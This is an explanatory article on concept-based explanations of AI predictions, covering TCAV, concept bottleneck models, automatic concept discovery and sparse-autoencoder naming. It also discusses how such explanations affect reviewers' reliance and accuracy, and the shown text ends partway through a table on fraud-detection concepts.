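# Concept-based explanations of AI predictions and their effect on human reviewers

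## What does a reviewer see in a concept-based explanation?

A concept-based explanation describes an AI prediction through ideas a person can name or recognise, such as "ran a red light" in an insurance claim or "striped chest" in a photograph of a bird. It is a form of explainable AI, a branch of research that tries to make the output of opaque models understandable to the people who use them. The better-known methods in that field score raw inputs, such as words, pixels or table columns, by how much they pushed a prediction one way or the other. Concept-based methods try to give the reviewer something closer to a reason. The reviewer, such as a claims adjuster or a doctor, sees the prediction and then makes or confirms the final decision. An explanation can make perfect sense to the reviewer without improving that decision, so it takes an experiment to find out whether it helps.

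Take an invented case. A driver sends her insurer this account of a collision:

> I was driving north on Mill Road at about twenty to six and it had started to rain. The light at Station Street turned red as I got there and I didn't stop in time. A van coming out of Station Street hit my passenger side. The van driver told me he was in a hurry. We both walked away fine.

An AI system processes the account and predicts that the insured driver is liable. With label-only support, the adjuster sees the account with the words "insured driver liable" beneath it. She can check the prediction only against the account itself.

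A feature attribution adds a score for each word. "Red" and "stop" might appear in dark orange because they pushed the prediction towards liability, and "hurry" in pale blue because it pushed the other way. The adjuster still has to work out why "red" counted. Presumably it was the traffic light, but a model that had picked up a spurious pattern about red cars could produce the same orange highlight. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field by Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), gives this as a main reason for moving to concepts, because knowing which parts of an input a network relies on may not tell anyone what it detects there.

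A concept-based explanation of the same prediction could show the phrase "ran a red light" and highlight the second sentence of the driver's account. The driver never used that phrase. It names a concept, an abstraction that covers her sentence and many others worded differently. The concept activation is a number for how strongly the model detects the concept in this case, such as 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The second sentence is the highlighted evidence, the part of the case shown as the basis for the concept. The adjuster can read that sentence and judge whether it describes someone running a red light.

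### The forms a display can take

The simplest display is a list of concepts marked present or absent. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) used one with people telling two species of sparrow apart. Next to the photograph were six boxes with names such as "white throat", "crested head" and "striped chest", blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if it had not. The researchers showed only six concepts to limit the mental load. The grey boxes are informative too, since the absence of a striped chest can help identify the species as much as its presence.

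A list of this kind leaves out how much each concept counted. Some displays therefore add weights, with a sign for the direction. Suppose the liability model multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and predicts "liable" when the total is above zero:

| Concept | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran a red light | 0.9 | +2.0 | +1.80 |
| Wet road | 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.24 |
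| Other driver speeding | 0.4 | −1.0 | −0.40 |
| Total | | | +1.16 |

If the cut-off for "present" is 0.5, a plain list would show "other driver speeding" in grey, although it took 0.40 off the total.

The simplest explanations show the reviewer one top concept and one highlight. Kenny and Shah (2024), in *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability*, used this form for accident statements, with a highlighted sentence representing the concept. It is quick to read but hides any evidence against the prediction, so an adjuster reviewing the Mill Road case would see the red light and nothing about the hurried van driver.

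Some concepts have no name. A model, or an algorithm run on its internal activity, may group similar cases, and the reviewer sees examples from the group. Poeta and colleagues imagine a bird classifier that forms a cluster of green birds. The reviewer has to work out what the images have in common. One person may see "green" and another "perched on a branch", and the display doesn't show which of them is right. Poeta and colleagues also count prototypes as concepts. These are representative training examples, or parts of them, such as the hooked beak of a parrot.

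### Present, detected, decisive

A blue box marked "striped chest" means only that the model's activation for that concept passed a threshold, though a reviewer could easily read it as a description of the bird. The bird may not have a striped chest, and the detection may not have affected the prediction.

Bogani and colleagues illustrate how these come apart with a bird whose chest is plainly striped. Their model fails to detect the stripes and names the wrong species. When a user switches the box on, the model recomputes and gets the species right. Here the concept was present, the model missed it, and the miss decided the outcome. (Their system is a concept bottleneck model, which computes its final prediction from the concepts alone, so a user can test a concept's influence directly by changing it.)

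The Mill Road figures show the opposite pattern. The model correctly detected that the road was wet, but deleting "wet road" only raises the total from 1.16 to 1.40 and doesn't change the prediction. Deleting "ran a red light" lowers the total to −0.64, which flips the prediction. A display that listed both concepts as present would not show the adjuster this difference. A model can also detect a concept that isn't there. The van driver's hurry might push "other driver speeding" over the threshold, though nobody in the account mentions his speed.

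A concept labelled as present in an image may not be visible there. The bird dataset that Bogani and colleagues used assigns concepts to whole species, so a bird photographed from behind can be labelled "striped breast" even though its breast is hidden. They chose images in which every concept was visible and checked the labels by hand. Otherwise, a reviewer who correctly saw no stripes would have disagreed with the official answer.

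Poeta and colleagues distinguish between explanations that relate a concept to the predicted class, those that tie it to a unit inside the network, and those that show which parts of the input best represent it. Many methods offer only one or two of these, and a highlighted sentence alone does not establish that the concept affected the prediction.

### Measuring whether it helped

The reviewer's task is to accept a prediction when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong prediction is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. A concept-based explanation ought to reduce both. A sound concept with sound evidence is a reason to accept the prediction, and a concept that plainly does not fit the case is a reason to look again.

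*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) noted that earlier experiments had focused on interpretability, trust and satisfaction and had seldom examined decisions. More recent work looks better in this respect. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies selected for measuring reliance objectively. Sixteen reported the accuracy of the final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance, eight reported under-reliance, and eight asked participants how confident they felt.

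Confidence and trust are worth recording, but they are attitudes. Bogani and colleagues measure confidence on a 13-point scale whose midpoint means a guess, and trust with eight questions at the end. A reviewer can score high on both and still accept every mistake the AI makes. Low trust doesn't guarantee scrutiny either. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that someone short of time may follow a system they do not trust. Review time is hard to interpret without accuracy, because a reviewer can finish quickly by accepting predictions without reading them.

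Agreement with the AI is the most tempting measure because researchers can count it without knowing the right answers. For example, an AI might correctly predict eight of ten insurance claims, each with two possible outcomes. One adjuster sees only the predictions, while another, equally able, also sees a highlighted concept for each.

| Cases | AI prediction | Adjuster with label only | Adjuster with concept and highlight |
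|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Right | Accepts: correct | Accepts: correct |
| 7–8 | Right | Rejects: under-reliance | Accepts: correct |
| 9–10 | Wrong | Rejects: correct | Accepts: over-reliance |
| Agreement with the AI | | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Correct final decisions | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Agreement rises from 60% to 100%, but accuracy stays the same because the explanation prevents two needless rejections and leads to two errors being accepted. The second adjuster now in effect approves every prediction, so the insurer would get the same decisions without her.

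How often people agree with an AI is generally only loosely related to how accurate their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. Their final accuracy could be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which predictions they follow.

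*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment of 6,400 trials that varied the explanations accompanying an AI's predictions. The type of explanation changed how often participants followed the AI but had no detectable effect on their accuracy.

Accuracy can mislead as well. Schoeffer and colleagues consider a reviewer who cannot tell right predictions from wrong ones at all. If the AI's accuracy is *p* and the reviewer accepts a share *a* of its predictions at random, then on two-way decisions the expected final accuracy is

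*a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *p*)

If the AI is right 80% of the time (*p* = 80%), a reviewer who accepts 60% of its predictions will be right 56% of the time. If an explanation persuades her to accept 90%, her accuracy rises to 74%, although she is no better at spotting errors. So when the AI is usually right, an explanation that only makes reviewers more compliant can appear to make them more discerning.

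Reporting results separately for the cases the AI got right and the cases it got wrong can show whether explanations make people more selective about following its advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) does this for explanations in plain language. Overall, the explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%. Their effect on how often participants followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so there was no sign that participants had become more selective. There was also no measurable drop in how often participants correctly overrode the AI.

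A reviewer who agrees with a wrong prediction may not have relied on it, because she might have made the same mistake alone. Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) raise this as a possible confounder in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*. Studies usually address it by asking for a judgement first, then showing the AI's prediction and checking whether the person switches. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when someone abandons a correct first judgement for wrong advice, and treats reliance as unknowable when the first judgement already matched the AI. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis used some version of this two-step procedure. However, Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may anchor on their first answer, and that many real workplaces show the prediction from the start.

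### The comparison groups

Suppose an experiment gives one group of adjusters no AI and another group predictions with concepts, and the second group does better. The concepts may not have contributed, because predictions that are usually correct help on their own. To measure the effect of the concepts, the experiment needs a third group that sees the same predictions on the same cases, but without the concepts.

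Bogani and colleagues asked 363 people to sort emails into fraudulent and legitimate. Participants without AI were right 76% of the time, those who saw only the AI's label 81%, and those who also saw the concepts 83%. Without the label-only group, the study would have shown a seven-point benefit from concept-based explanations. The label alone accounted for five of those points, and the other two could be due to chance.

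Including a no-AI group helps avoid a different mistake. If seeing only the prediction causes reviewers to make more errors, an explanation that merely offsets those extra errors will look helpful compared with the prediction alone, even though reviewers would have done just as well without the AI.

Published studies often lack either an unaided group or a label-only group, which sees the model's prediction without an explanation. Kenny and Shah acknowledge that, without a label-only group, they cannot separate the effect of their explanation from that of the prediction. Bogani and colleagues criticize an earlier experiment by Furby and colleagues, in which people with dermatology expertise could correct a model's concepts, because it had no unaided group, no label-only group and no group that saw the concepts but could not change them.

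Explanations can help reviewers perform better than they do with the predicted label alone, although this is a demanding comparison. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) gave domain experts either predictions alone or predictions with a heatmap over the image. In the manufacturing task, the median error rate with heatmaps was a fifth of the rate without them. Heatmaps are feature attributions, so this result does not directly carry over to concept-based explanations.

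Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues propose a slightly stricter test, in which the comparison group sees the model's confidence along with its prediction, because a low confidence score already gives reviewers a simple sign of a possible error. They tested this with people checking legal claims against contracts. Once participants had the prediction and the confidence score, neither highlighted passages nor influential training examples improved their decisions.

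## How does a model's internal activity become a named concept?

An ordinary neural network passes each case through a series of layers, and each layer turns the case into a list of numbers called activations. A layer of 2,000 units thus places every case at a point in a 2,000-dimensional space. The units have no labels such as "ran a red light" or "striped chest", so before a reviewer can see a concept, someone has to link a direction or region of that space to a description in words. Researchers can search a trained model for a concept they already have in mind, train the model to compute the concept as a step towards the prediction, or let an algorithm find patterns and name them afterwards. The choice affects how much labelled data they need and whether a reviewer can change a concept and see what happens to the prediction.

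### Fitting a direction to examples

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector (CAV), which defines a concept through examples. An analyst could use a CAV to test whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras.

1. She collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. They can be new to the classifier. For one test, Kim and colleagues took just 30 pictures per concept from a search engine.
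2. She runs both sets through the classifier and records the activations at one layer.
3. She fits a linear classifier to those activations. This draws a flat boundary through the space, with the striped pictures mostly on one side and the random ones mostly on the other.
4. She takes the normal of that boundary, the arrow at right angles to it, pointing towards the striped side. Scaled to length 1, this arrow is the CAV for "striped" at that layer.

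An analyst can check what a concept activation vector (CAV) has captured by ranking pictures according to how closely their activations align with it. When Kim and colleagues did this with pictures of stripes, the ones closest to a CAV for "CEO" were pinstripes, presumably because chief executives wear suits. A CAV captures whatever distinguishes the chosen examples from the random pictures, which may not be quite what the analyst intended.

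So far the CAV only detects stripes. To find out whether stripes influence the prediction, the analyst nudges a picture's activations a tiny distance ε along the arrow and sees how the score for "zebra" responds:

*S*(*x*) = [*h*(*f*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *h*(*f*(*x*))] / ε, as ε shrinks to zero

Here *f*(*x*) stands for the activations of picture *x*, *v* for the CAV, and *h* for the rest of the network, which turns activations into the zebra score. This is a directional derivative, and there is a shortcut for computing it:

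*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

The gradient ∇*h* lists how fast the zebra score rises with each activation. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. In a layer with only two units, a CAV of (0.6, 0.8) and a gradient of (0.5, −0.1) give

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−0.1) = 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22

The result is positive, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for this picture, even though the second unit on its own lowers it.

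Testing with CAVs, or TCAV, repeats the calculation for every picture of the class and reports the share with a positive result:

TCAV score = (number of class cases with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of class cases)

If the result is positive for 78 of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.78.

That figure means little by itself, because two sets of random pictures also produce a CAV, which may by chance raise the zebra score for most zebras. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the CAV many times, typically 500, with a different random set each time. They then run a two-sided t-test of whether the TCAV scores differ from 0.5, the value they would expect if the concept had nothing to do with the class. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) reports that Kim and colleagues' published code instead compares the scores with those of CAVs trained on random pictures. Either version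 of the test can reject chance results. In one layer of a standard network, the concept "dotted" scored highly for zebras, but the test rejected it.

Kim and colleagues also tried TCAV where they knew roughly what the right answer was. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed in each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested each network on pictures without captions to see whether it had relied on the picture or the caption. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty people then tried to judge which of the two had mattered more, using saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the influential pixels. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The participants never saw TCAV scores, so the experiment did not test whether they would have read those any better.

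### From the class to the case on the screen

A TCAV score of 0.78 means that moving the model's internal activity towards "striped" raises its zebra score for 78% of zebra pictures. A reviewer may be looking at one of the other 22%, where the same step lowers the zebra score. TCAV also records only whether the score rises or falls, not by how much, so a picture in which stripes barely matter counts as much as one in which they decide the outcome.

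TCAV suits a developer better than a reviewer. Kim and colleagues applied it to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. TCAV gave a fairly high score for the mild grade to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more serious grade. The model often graded mild cases as moderate, so the score pointed to a plausible reason. A doctor looking at one patient's retina would still not know whether aneurysms had affected that patient's grade.

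Showing her *S*(*x*) for the open case could mislead her, because *S*(*x*) is a slope, and the slope at one point is a poor measure of how much the concept has contributed overall. Suppose a model turns a total into a probability with an S-shaped logistic curve, and each unit of "striped" adds 2 to the total. A picture with three units of "striped" has a total of 4, which gives a zebra probability of 0.98. The curve is almost flat there, so the slope along the CAV is only about 0.04. Removing the three units lowers the total to −2 and the probability to 0.12, so the stripes account for most of the prediction even though the slope is small.

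Schrouff and colleagues deal with this by combining CAVs with integrated gradients, an existing method that starts from an uninformative baseline, moves in small steps to the actual case, and adds up the slopes along the way. Their score for a concept, which they call integrated conceptual sensitivity, is

ICS = [(*f*(*x*) − *a*′) · *v*] × (average slope along *v* on the way from *a*′ to *f*(*x*))

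where *a*′ stands for the baseline's activations. The first factor says how far the case lies from the baseline in the direction of the concept, and the second says how much that distance matters to the prediction. If the baseline is the same case with some of the concept subtracted, the formula reduces to a difference between two predictions:

ICS = *h*(*f*(*x*)) − *h*(*a*′)

In the zebra example this is 0.98 − 0.12 = 0.86, which is a number a reviewer could use.

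The choice of baseline remains a weakness. Schrouff and colleagues tried black images, white images and cases with the concept removed, and each represents a different notion of the concept's absence. The scores for several concepts also need not add up to the prediction, so displaying them as shares of a whole would be misleading.

They also found a problem with TCAV. They trained a small network to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones in images where the bars were randomly red or green. Colour could not help with the task, and the network classified every test image correctly. TCAV still rated colour as significant in two of the three layers, because the network encoded colour and the tiny slopes along the colour direction tended to have the same sign. The integrated score put colour close to zero and orientation at about plus or minus 50 percentage points.

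Schrouff and colleagues then asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to guess whether a network would label each of 40 images "zebra". Participants were right 69% of the time without explanations, 65% with class-level concept scores, and 82% when they also had scores for the individual image. This supports explaining the individual prediction instead of the class. However, the gain was mostly on images that the network got right or that people found hard to label. On the 11 images the network got wrong, accuracy rose from 68% to 74%, a difference that could be chance. Those images matter most for a reviewer. Participants were also predicting the network's output, whereas a reviewer has to decide whether to accept it.

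### When one direction is not enough

How well a CAV works depends on how well a flat boundary separates the activations of examples that have the concept from those that don't. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, point out that a network can tell classes apart even when no such boundary exists for a concept. Their example uses four animals. Suppose a two-unit layer places tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one of these animals from the other three, so the network can still identify each species. But no straight line has the tigers and zebras on one side and the lions and cows on the other, so there is no useful CAV for "striped".

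Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region. For any point in the space, they compare how close it lies to the examples with the concept and to those without it:

density = (average closeness to examples with the concept) − (average closeness to examples without it)

Closeness is measured by a kernel, a function that is large for neighbouring points and shrinks with distance. A positive density means the point has mostly striped neighbours. In practice, a support vector classifier with the same kind of kernel gives a similar region with less computation. The region can have several separate parts, such as one around the tigers and another around the zebras.

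With 200 examples that had the concept and 200 that didn't, these regions identified concepts in new cases more accurately than CAVs did, especially in later layers. Crabbé and van der Schaar also define a class-level score, TCAR, which is the share of a class's cases that fall inside the region. They compared TCAR and TCAV scores with the share of each class that had the concept according to human labels. On datasets of handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, the correlations were 1.00, 0.99 and 0.86 for TCAR, and 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV. For example, TCAV wrongly linked American crows with yellow wings.

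The comparison is a little unfair to TCAV, because TCAR records how often a concept is present in a class, while TCAV is meant to measure whether the concept moves the prediction. A concept that every member of the class shares may have no effect on the prediction. A region can show a reviewer that the case under review resembles other striped cases, and an ordinary feature attribution applied to the density can show which pixels are responsible for the resemblance. Both are evidence that the network detected stripes, but not that stripes affected its prediction.

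### Building the concepts into the model

Everything so far examines a model that learned its task without the concepts. A concept bottleneck model (CBM), such as the one behind the sparrow display, has to go through them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the prediction as

*ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*))

Here *g* is the concept encoder, which turns the input *x* into one value per concept, and *f* is the task predictor, which turns those values into the final prediction. (This *f* is unrelated to the *f* in the CAV formulas.) In one application, the input is a knee x-ray. The encoder estimates ten clinical features, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the predictor grades the severity of arthritis from these ten numbers alone. Koh and colleagues built such models from standard networks by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and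 training each unit to match its concept's label. This requires concept labels for the training cases. For the knees, radiologists had assessed the ten features across more than 36,000 data points.

The two parts can be trained in different ways. Independent training fits the predictor to the true concept labels and the encoder to the images, and puts them together only at the end. Sequential training fits the encoder first and then trains the predictor on the encoder's output, so that the predictor can adjust to the encoder's typical mistakes. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

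task error + λ × concept error

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. With a small λ, the concept units can drift away from their labels if that helps the final prediction.

On the x-rays, all three versions were about as accurate as a standard network or slightly better. On a task with 200 bird species and 112 concepts, the standard network misclassified 17.5% of photographs, the joint model 19.9%, and the other two about 24%. Forcing the prediction through concepts can therefore reduce accuracy, but doesn't always. Koh and colleagues also tried to read the bird concepts out of the standard network with linear classifiers, much as one does to obtain a CAV. The classifiers got 9% of concept labels wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models, so concepts are evidently easier to read from a model trained to represent them.

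The main attraction for a reviewer is concept correction. Koh and colleagues imagine a radiologist who notices that a "bone spur" is really an artefact in the image. To see what happens next, suppose a simple model predicts "severe" when its total is above zero, using these invented numbers:

| | Detected value | Weight | Contribution | Contribution after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint space narrowing | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
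| Bone spur | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 0.00 |
| Constant | | | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Total | | | 0.55 | −0.80 |
| Prediction | | | Severe | Not severe |

When the radiologist sets "bone spur" to 0, the predictor recalculates its sum and the label flips. The encoder does not process the x-ray again, so if the artefact had also distorted the estimate of joint space narrowing, that value would stay at 0.6 until she changed it too. The label would also have flipped if she had been wrong about the artefact.

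If the predictor takes raw concept scores instead of values between 0 and 1, it is unclear which numbers should stand for "yes" and "no", because raw scores have no fixed minimum or maximum. Koh and colleagues use the 95th percentile of that concept's scores in the training data for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no". *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the same convention. Koh and colleagues suspect that this makeshift rule is part of the reason corrections helped their sequential and joint bird models less than the independent one.

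They simulated a reviewer's corrections using the dataset's labels. On the knee x-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 3. But in a joint model with a very small λ, replacing the detected values with the true ones made the predictions slightly worse. The units in that model had drifted from the concepts they were named after, so the true values were the wrong input for the predictor. Even scores that look accurate may carry information that the concept's name doesn't cover, which researchers call concept leakage.

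A CAV offers no equally clean way to make a correction. One can push a case's activations along the arrow, but as Koh and colleagues note, it is unclear how to do so without disturbing other concepts at the same time. (Kenny and Shah's model for accident statements represents its concepts in yet another way, as prototypes.)

### Patterns that people have to name

With CAVs and CBMs, someone has to think of the concept beforehand. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) try to remove that step in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. Their method, ACE, takes around 50 images of one class and cuts each into segments at three levels of detail, to catch textures, parts and whole objects. It enlarges every segment to full image size, records the network's activations for it, and groups segments with similar activations. After dropping outliers, it computes a TCAV score for each group.

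This can turn up concepts an analyst might not have thought to test. For basketball, the most important group consisted of players' jerseys, and the ball ranked lower. Ghorbani and colleagues found jerseys in 48 of the 50 training images they checked.

ACE, however, produces only groups of image fragments, and the researchers supplied the word "jersey". They asked 30 people to describe groups of fragments in one word, and on average 56% gave the most common word or a synonym of it. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". People were much more reliable at seeing that fragments belonged together than at agreeing on a name. In a separate test, they spotted the odd one out among six images 99% of the time.

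ACE also puts each segment in exactly one group, and it is hard to tell how much information the grouping loses. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, replace the grouping with non-negative matrix factorisation. Their method, ICE, describes the activations at each location in an image as a sum of concept directions, each in an amount of zero or more. Take a layer with three units and the concept directions (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 1). A location with activations (3, 4, 1) then contains two parts of the first concept and one part of the second, because

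2 × (1, 2, 0) + 1 × (1, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 1)

Real activations rarely equal a sum of concepts exactly. Researchers can test whether the difference matters by feeding the sum into the rest of the network in place of the original activation. If the prediction changes, the concepts have missed something the prediction depended on.

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of finding the directions. Principal component analysis, a standard technique for summarising data, preserved the network's predictions best, but people found its concepts the hardest to use. In an experiment, 157 participants matched a highlighted part of an image to one of five concepts. For one of the networks, they were right 74% of the time with non-negative factorisation, 66% with clustering and 38% with principal components, where guessing would give 20%. The advantage of factorisation over clustering was statistically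 significant in only one of three settings. Factorisation preserved predictions nearly as well as principal components and was far easier to understand, which makes it a sensible compromise.

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) applies the same factorisation to rectangular crops of images. It selects the images by the network's predictions rather than their official labels, so images the network misclassified are included. When a concept looks jumbled, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer, which can split it into clearer sub-concepts. To measure importance, CRAFT varies the amounts of the concepts and calculates how much of the resulting change in the class score is due to each. It can then draw a separate heatmap for every concept in the image being viewed.

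Fel and colleagues' main example is a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a network labelled "shovel". An ordinary heatmap shows which areas influenced the prediction but doesn't explain the error. CRAFT finds two concepts in the image that the researchers interpret as "dirt" and "ski pants", both common in training pictures of people shovelling. This is one hand-picked image, and the researchers chose the names themselves, but it shows the kind of clue a reviewer would want when a prediction makes no sense.

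*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor, HU-MCD. It uses a separate AI model to outline the objects and parts in each image, which gives cleaner pieces than ACE's segments. It also lets a concept span several directions. The concepts' contributions, plus a remainder for whatever they fail to cover, add up to the class score, so a reviewer could see how much of a prediction the concepts leave unexplained.

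Grobrügge and colleagues asked 41 people to match highlighted image regions to concepts. Participants succeeded 70% of the time with HU-MCD, 43% with ACE and 31% with the method HU-MCD builds on. Even with HU-MCD, they rated only 67% of the concepts as recognisable. The test covered just ten image classes, such as zebras and police vans, which are probably easier to interpret than x-rays or insurance claims.

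### Language models as the source of names

Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models to name concepts. In one approach, the language model writes the list of concepts before training begins. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes how this works in a label-free CBM. A language model proposes concepts for the task, and a filter removes the poor ones. CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text, then scores the images for each concept. The bottleneck learns from these scores, so nobody has to label thousands of photographs by hand.

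*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) argues that concepts chosen in advance can be useless for the task or impossible to learn from the available images. Some, such as "spicy" or "loud", are not even visual. The paper instead starts from what a trained network already represents, using a sparse autoencoder.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a layer of its own. That layer usually has more units than the original, but training allows only a few to be active at a time. If *a* is the original list of activations and *â* the rebuilt one, training minimises

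‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ × (sum of the activations in the autoencoder's own layer)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most units at zero. With both terms in place, individual units often come to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a texture or an object part. *Position* (2025), a paper on using sparse autoencoders for discovery, distinguishes a feature, which is the number a unit computes, from a concept, which is a quality that can be described in words. The two may or may not match, so displaying a feature under a concept's name amounts to claiming that they do.

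Checking that claim by hand is impractical because these autoencoders can have more than 100,000 units, according to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026). The usual solution is to collect the texts or images that activate a unit most strongly and have a language model identify what they have in common. *ConceptScope* (2025) uses OpenAI's GPT-4o for this. It also computes each unit's activation for each small patch of an image to show roughly where the concept appears.

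De Santis and colleagues go further and build a CBM from the results. They show GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activate a unit, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it, five of which were chosen to look similar to the first ten. GPT-4.1 then proposes a name for the concept, but isn't allowed to use the name of a class. They treat this name as a hypothesis and have GPT-4.1 mark the concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images. They then train a new concept layer on these labels and fit a simple linear classifier on top. When using the same number of concepts per decision, these models were more accurate than earlier CBMs.

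De Santis and colleagues train the new concept layer to match the name, so the name is more likely to be a fair description than if they had simply attached it to the autoencoder's unit. But the layer's concepts show a reviewer why the new bottleneck model made its prediction, and the original network may have based its prediction on something else.

*Concepts from Representations* (2026) adds a quality check in which language models score each candidate concept on whether it is visible, helps to tell the classes apart, and avoids shortcuts such as the background. The method discards concepts with low scores. The remaining concepts should make sense to a reviewer, but the language models' scores also determine which patterns can be given as reasons.

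The table compares these methods. A concept is on the path to the prediction if the model computes its output from the concept's value, so changing the value can change the output.

| Method | Data needed | On the path to the prediction? | What the reviewer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAV with TCAV | Examples of each concept, random examples, cases from the class | No | How often a concept pushes cases of a whole class towards its label |
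| CAV with integrated gradients | Examples of each concept, random examples, a baseline | No | A positive or negative score for each concept in the open case |
| Concept activation regions | Examples with and without each concept | No | Whether the open case resembles cases with the concept, and which pixels are responsible |
| Concept bottleneck model | Concept labels for the training cases | Yes | Concept values she can correct, and the recomputed prediction |
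| ACE | Images of a class | No | Groups of image segments without names, each with a class-level score |
| ICE, CRAFT and HU-MCD | Images of a class | No | Example image parts without names, and where each concept appears in the open image |
| Label-free CBM | Training images, a language model's list of concepts, a model that matches images to text | Yes | Correctable concept values under names a language model proposed |
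| Bottleneck built from a sparse autoencoder (De Santis and colleagues) | A trained network, its training images, names and labels from a language model | Yes, in the new model | Correctable concept values under names a language model inferred from images |

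## Who chooses the concepts, and how many can a reviewer use?

The Mill Road model could cite a red light only because it had a concept for one. If "blocked view of the junction" were missing from its concepts, adjusters would not see it in an explanation, even when a blocked view decided the claim. A list of concepts can come from people who do the job, rules a company already uses, the model's own activations, or a language model. Most methods also need labels showing which concepts are present in each training case, and these tend to cost far more than the list.

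### Asking experts

Experts know which concepts matter for a decision and what their colleagues call them, but their time is expensive. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues point out in *Measuring What Matters* (2026) that having *m* concepts to annotate multiplies the annotation cost by *m*. Annotators can also disagree, as they do over liability concepts in accident statements, or leave something out.

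Skirzyński and colleagues used pictures of invented robots to test the effect of missing concepts. A known formula classifies each robot as a "Glorp" or a "Drent" based on its body parts, including whether its feet are pointed or flat. The researchers imitated annotators who had seen only six of the ten foot shapes and had listed each of the six as a separate concept. In the test pictures, 40% of the robots had one of the other four shapes. Even with every listed concept set to its true value, the concept bottleneck model (CBM) correctly classified only 77% of the robots with unlisted foot shapes, compared with 92% of the rest. With the right list, the figures were 91% and 93%. Reviewers therefore can't fix errors caused by a missing concept by correcting the values of the listed ones.

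### Reusing business rules

In *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge*, Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) found a way to avoid most of the labelling. They built their system, JOEL, in five steps for analysts who review online payments for fraud.

1. With the help of fraud analysts, they drew up a taxonomy of patterns that analysts look for. Narrow patterns such as a malformed address belong to broader concepts such as "suspicious billing shipping". A few concepts, such as "good customer history", are signs that a payment is legitimate.
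2. They linked these concepts to an existing set of fraud rules, making about 300 links under the supervision of specialists. For example, a rule that fires when a customer has tried several cards in a week maps to both "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment".
3. They used the links to label 9.3 million transactions automatically. About 2% of the transactions were fraudulent.
4. They trained a neural network to predict the concepts and, from them, the fraud decision, much like a jointly trained CBM.
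5. Three in-house fraud experts reviewed 1,561 transactions and marked the concepts they saw. The researchers used 1,000 of these to retrain and tune the model and kept 561 for the final test.

Each concept's score is its AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random transaction with the concept above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows six of the twelve concepts.

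| Concept | Tested on rule-based labels | Tested on experts' labels, before feedback | Tested on experts' labels, after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious items | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Suspicious IP address | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Suspicious customer | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| All details match | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Nothing suspicious | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Good customer history | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
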